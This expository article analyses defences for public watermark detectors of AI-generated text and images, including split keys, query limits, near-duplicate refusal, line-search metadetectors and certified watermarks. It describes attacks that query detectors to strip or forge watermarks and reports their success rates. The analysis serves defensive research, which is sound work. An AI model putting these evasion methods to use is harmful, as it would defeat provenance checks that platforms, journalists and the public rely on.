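Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The model picks one of them at random for each token. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps a private detector that uses both. The idea of publishing part of a key goes back to 1997 work on video watermarks.

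An attacker who stops as soon as the public detector's answer changes has usually not removed enough of the watermark to fool the private one. When the attacker could replace up to 40% of the text, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Fools the public detector | Fools the private detector | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the public answer changes | 99.1% | 10.4% | 0.022 |
| Continue to twice as many replacements | 93.4% | 54.5% | 0.042 |
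| Continue to three times as many | 94.9% | 69.3% | 0.052 |
| Replace 40% without querying | 91.8% | 77.0% | 0.055 |

The stopping rule that changes the text least also leaves the watermark easiest for the company to find. Success against the public detector falls after the first row because later replacements are also random, and some raise the score back above the threshold.

The company can also compare the scores for the two keys. They should be about equal in untouched text, so a large difference suggests that someone used the public detector to choose edits. This test works well against an attacker who sees token scores. When such an attacker replaced 20% of the text, 99.2% of the results fooled the private detector, but the comparison exposed 97.1% of those. The test is much weaker against an attacker who deliberately keeps the difference small, and the best forgery attack of this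 kind succeeded on 44.7% of texts. The test exposed none of the yes-or-no attacks in the table, because random replacements weaken both halves of the watermark equally.

The public detector is less reliable for honest users because it uses only half of the signal. It missed 9.0% of untouched watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the private detector. It is least reliable on short texts. Given only the first 100 tokens, it found the watermark in 24.6% of texts, compared with 57.7% for the private detector. Comparing the scores adds a second chance of a false alarm, so the company would wrongly flag about two in 1,000 unmarked texts instead of one.

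### Limits per account

Milis and colleagues suggest that companies could limit the number of queries, but they didn't test this. At ten queries a day, some of the attacks from earlier sections would take this long on one account:

| What the attacker does | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tries five rephrased versions of a text | 5 | 1 day |
| Tries seven compressed copies of an image, then runs a ten-step binary search | 17 | 2 days |
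| Completes one HopSkipJump iteration on a 128 × 128 image | 133 | 2 weeks |
| Uses WEvade-B-Q's default budget | 2,000 | 200 days |
| Measures every pixel of a 512 × 512 image once | 262,144 | 72 years |

A limit on repeated queries makes long searches impractical but hardly affects short ones. It keeps the attacker from making the perturbation much smaller, but it can't bring the evasion rate down to zero, because an image attack begins with a copy in which the detector already misses the watermark.

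The starting point therefore matters more when queries are strictly limited. With 17 queries, the size of the perturbation depends almost entirely on the starting point and the binary search, but an attack with thousands of queries can make up for a bad starting point, at least when it is untargeted, as in the DPAttack tests.

The stopping rule determines how many images the attacker can process. An allowance of 300 queries a month covers 17 images at 17 queries each, but only two at 133 queries each. An attacker who accepts a more visible change can stop sooner and process more images, so a limit protects best against attackers who need many high-quality images.

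The limit also restricts honest users. A journalist checking 40 clips after a breaking news event would need four days on one account. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to trusted partners, such as social media platforms and plagiarism-screening services, which would help people who work for such organisations but not freelancers. Requiring a login also prevents people from checking files anonymously. Because the limit applies to each account, its strength depends on how hard it is to open more accounts.

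### Refusing near-duplicates

A service can also look for attacks by comparing uploads, since attack queries on one image are often nearly identical. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier uploads and refuses to answer, or blocks the account, when too many new ones nearly match them. Blacklight is one such defence for image classifiers.

This would work less well for a public watermark detector, because honest users upload near-duplicates too. Thousands of people may check the same viral picture, each with a slightly different crop or compression. Google encourages this by telling Gemini app users to crop tightly around a screenshot and SynthID Detector users to upload the best-quality copy available. A careful person might upload a screenshot, then a tighter crop, then the original file. Refusing the third upload would withhold the most reliable answer. Comparing uploads only within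 one account avoids most of these conflicts with honest use, but misses an attack spread over several accounts.

The service must also keep a record of what people have checked. Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector* reports that Google deletes uploads after the check. A service could delete the files and keep compact fingerprints for comparison, but a fingerprint can still show that a particular account checked a particular picture.

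### Recognising a search from its queries

Watermarking researchers developed a more specific form of monitoring called the metadetector, a second program that checks the queries and leaves the detector unchanged. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, by Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, describes two kinds. One tests for queries that cluster near the decision boundary, and the other for queries that lie on a line.

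Queries clustered near the detection boundary can reveal an attacker. In the WEvade tests, the watermark has 30 bits and the single-tail detector requires at least 26 to match. The chance that an unmarked image matches on 24 to 27 bits, just either side of the boundary, is about 7 in 10,000. If someone checks ten unrelated unmarked images, the chance that three or more fall in this range is about 4 in 100 million. An attacker searching along the boundary sends most of their queries there. However, an honest user may do the same with watermarked images that have passed through several websites, because repeated compression can damage the watermark until it is barely detectable.

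A line search leaves an even clearer trace. If a binary search queries positions 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, the third image is the exact average of the first two, which honest users don't upload. All the images in a line search are mixtures of the same two images, so when the metadetector subtracts the average of the queried images from each one, the remainders are all multiples of a single pattern. Ten unrelated photographs, by comparison, differ in nine independent ways. Tondi and colleagues measure this with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in which data varies.

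In their experiments, the improved version also detected attacks reliably when very few of the queries in a batch belonged to a line search. It can monitor several users at once, which matters when each account sends only ten queries a day. Its theory assumes that uploads from honest users are unrelated to each other. Copies of one viral picture break this assumption, although ordinary copies rarely lie exactly on a line.

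When the metadetector flags an attack, the service can ban the user or switch to a more complicated detection rule, so a false alarm can penalize an honest user. Mynavi News reports that Gemini, Google Search and Chrome together handle over a million SynthID checks a day. At that volume, a metadetector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 batches of ten uploads would flag about one honest user a day.

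Some attacks report avoiding query monitoring, including DPAttack, for which Liu and colleagues give a detection rate of 0% against Blacklight.

### Answers that reveal less

The study of text watermarks gives a strong reason to withhold scores and p-values, since both made forgery possible. But without them, honest users can't tell a clear result from a borderline one, or a generated picture from a retouched photograph.

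Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, announced a limited-access version of Google's website that could highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark. This is useful to a journalist who suspects that someone has inserted a fake scene into a real video. But a result for each of ten segments gives ten yes-or-no answers per upload, so a limit on uploads restricts information less than it seems to.

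Milis and colleagues also mention having the detector answer by coin flip when the score is close to the threshold, much as Broken Arrows made its answers partly random. If the same 30-bit single-tail detector flips a coin whenever 24 to 27 bits match, the false-alarm rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to 36 in 100,000, because far more unmarked images match on 24 or 25 bits than on 26 or more. Flipping coins only above the old threshold would avoid this increase, but the detector would miss more watermarked images. Tondi and colleagues consider such defences weak because an attacker can average out the randomness.

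### Watermarks with a guaranteed tolerance

The protections described so far make the search slower or easier to notice. A certified watermark instead guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can remove it, whatever the attacker's starting point, stopping rule or number of queries.

The smoothed detector in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, which takes the median bitwise accuracy over many noisy copies of the image, gives a guarantee of this kind. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 size of $R$, the new median can't fall below a certain percentile of the old accuracies, namely the share

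$$\Phi(-R/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $R = \sigma$ this is the 16th percentile, for $2\sigma$ the 2nd, and for $3\sigma$ roughly the lowest one in 740. If the accuracy at that percentile is still above the threshold, the watermark survives every change of that size.

The number of noisy copies limits the perturbation size that the guarantee can cover. With the published settings, which use 10,000 copies, the lowest percentile the detector can estimate is about 0.07%. This corresponds to $R = 3.2\sigma$, so the guarantee ends at an ℓ2 size of about 0.3, however robust the watermark is. Doubling that limit at the same noise level would take about 90 billion copies. The designers could double the noise instead, but the decoder would then have to recover the watermark from noisier copies, which may require a stronger and more visible mark.

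Honest users would mainly notice slower checks. For a service that checks a million images a day, decoding 10,000 copies of each upload would mean 10 billion decodings a day.

The guarantee also covers only very small changes to pixel values. It does not cover a barely visible one-pixel shift of the picture, like the one Westfeld tried in the first BOWS contest.
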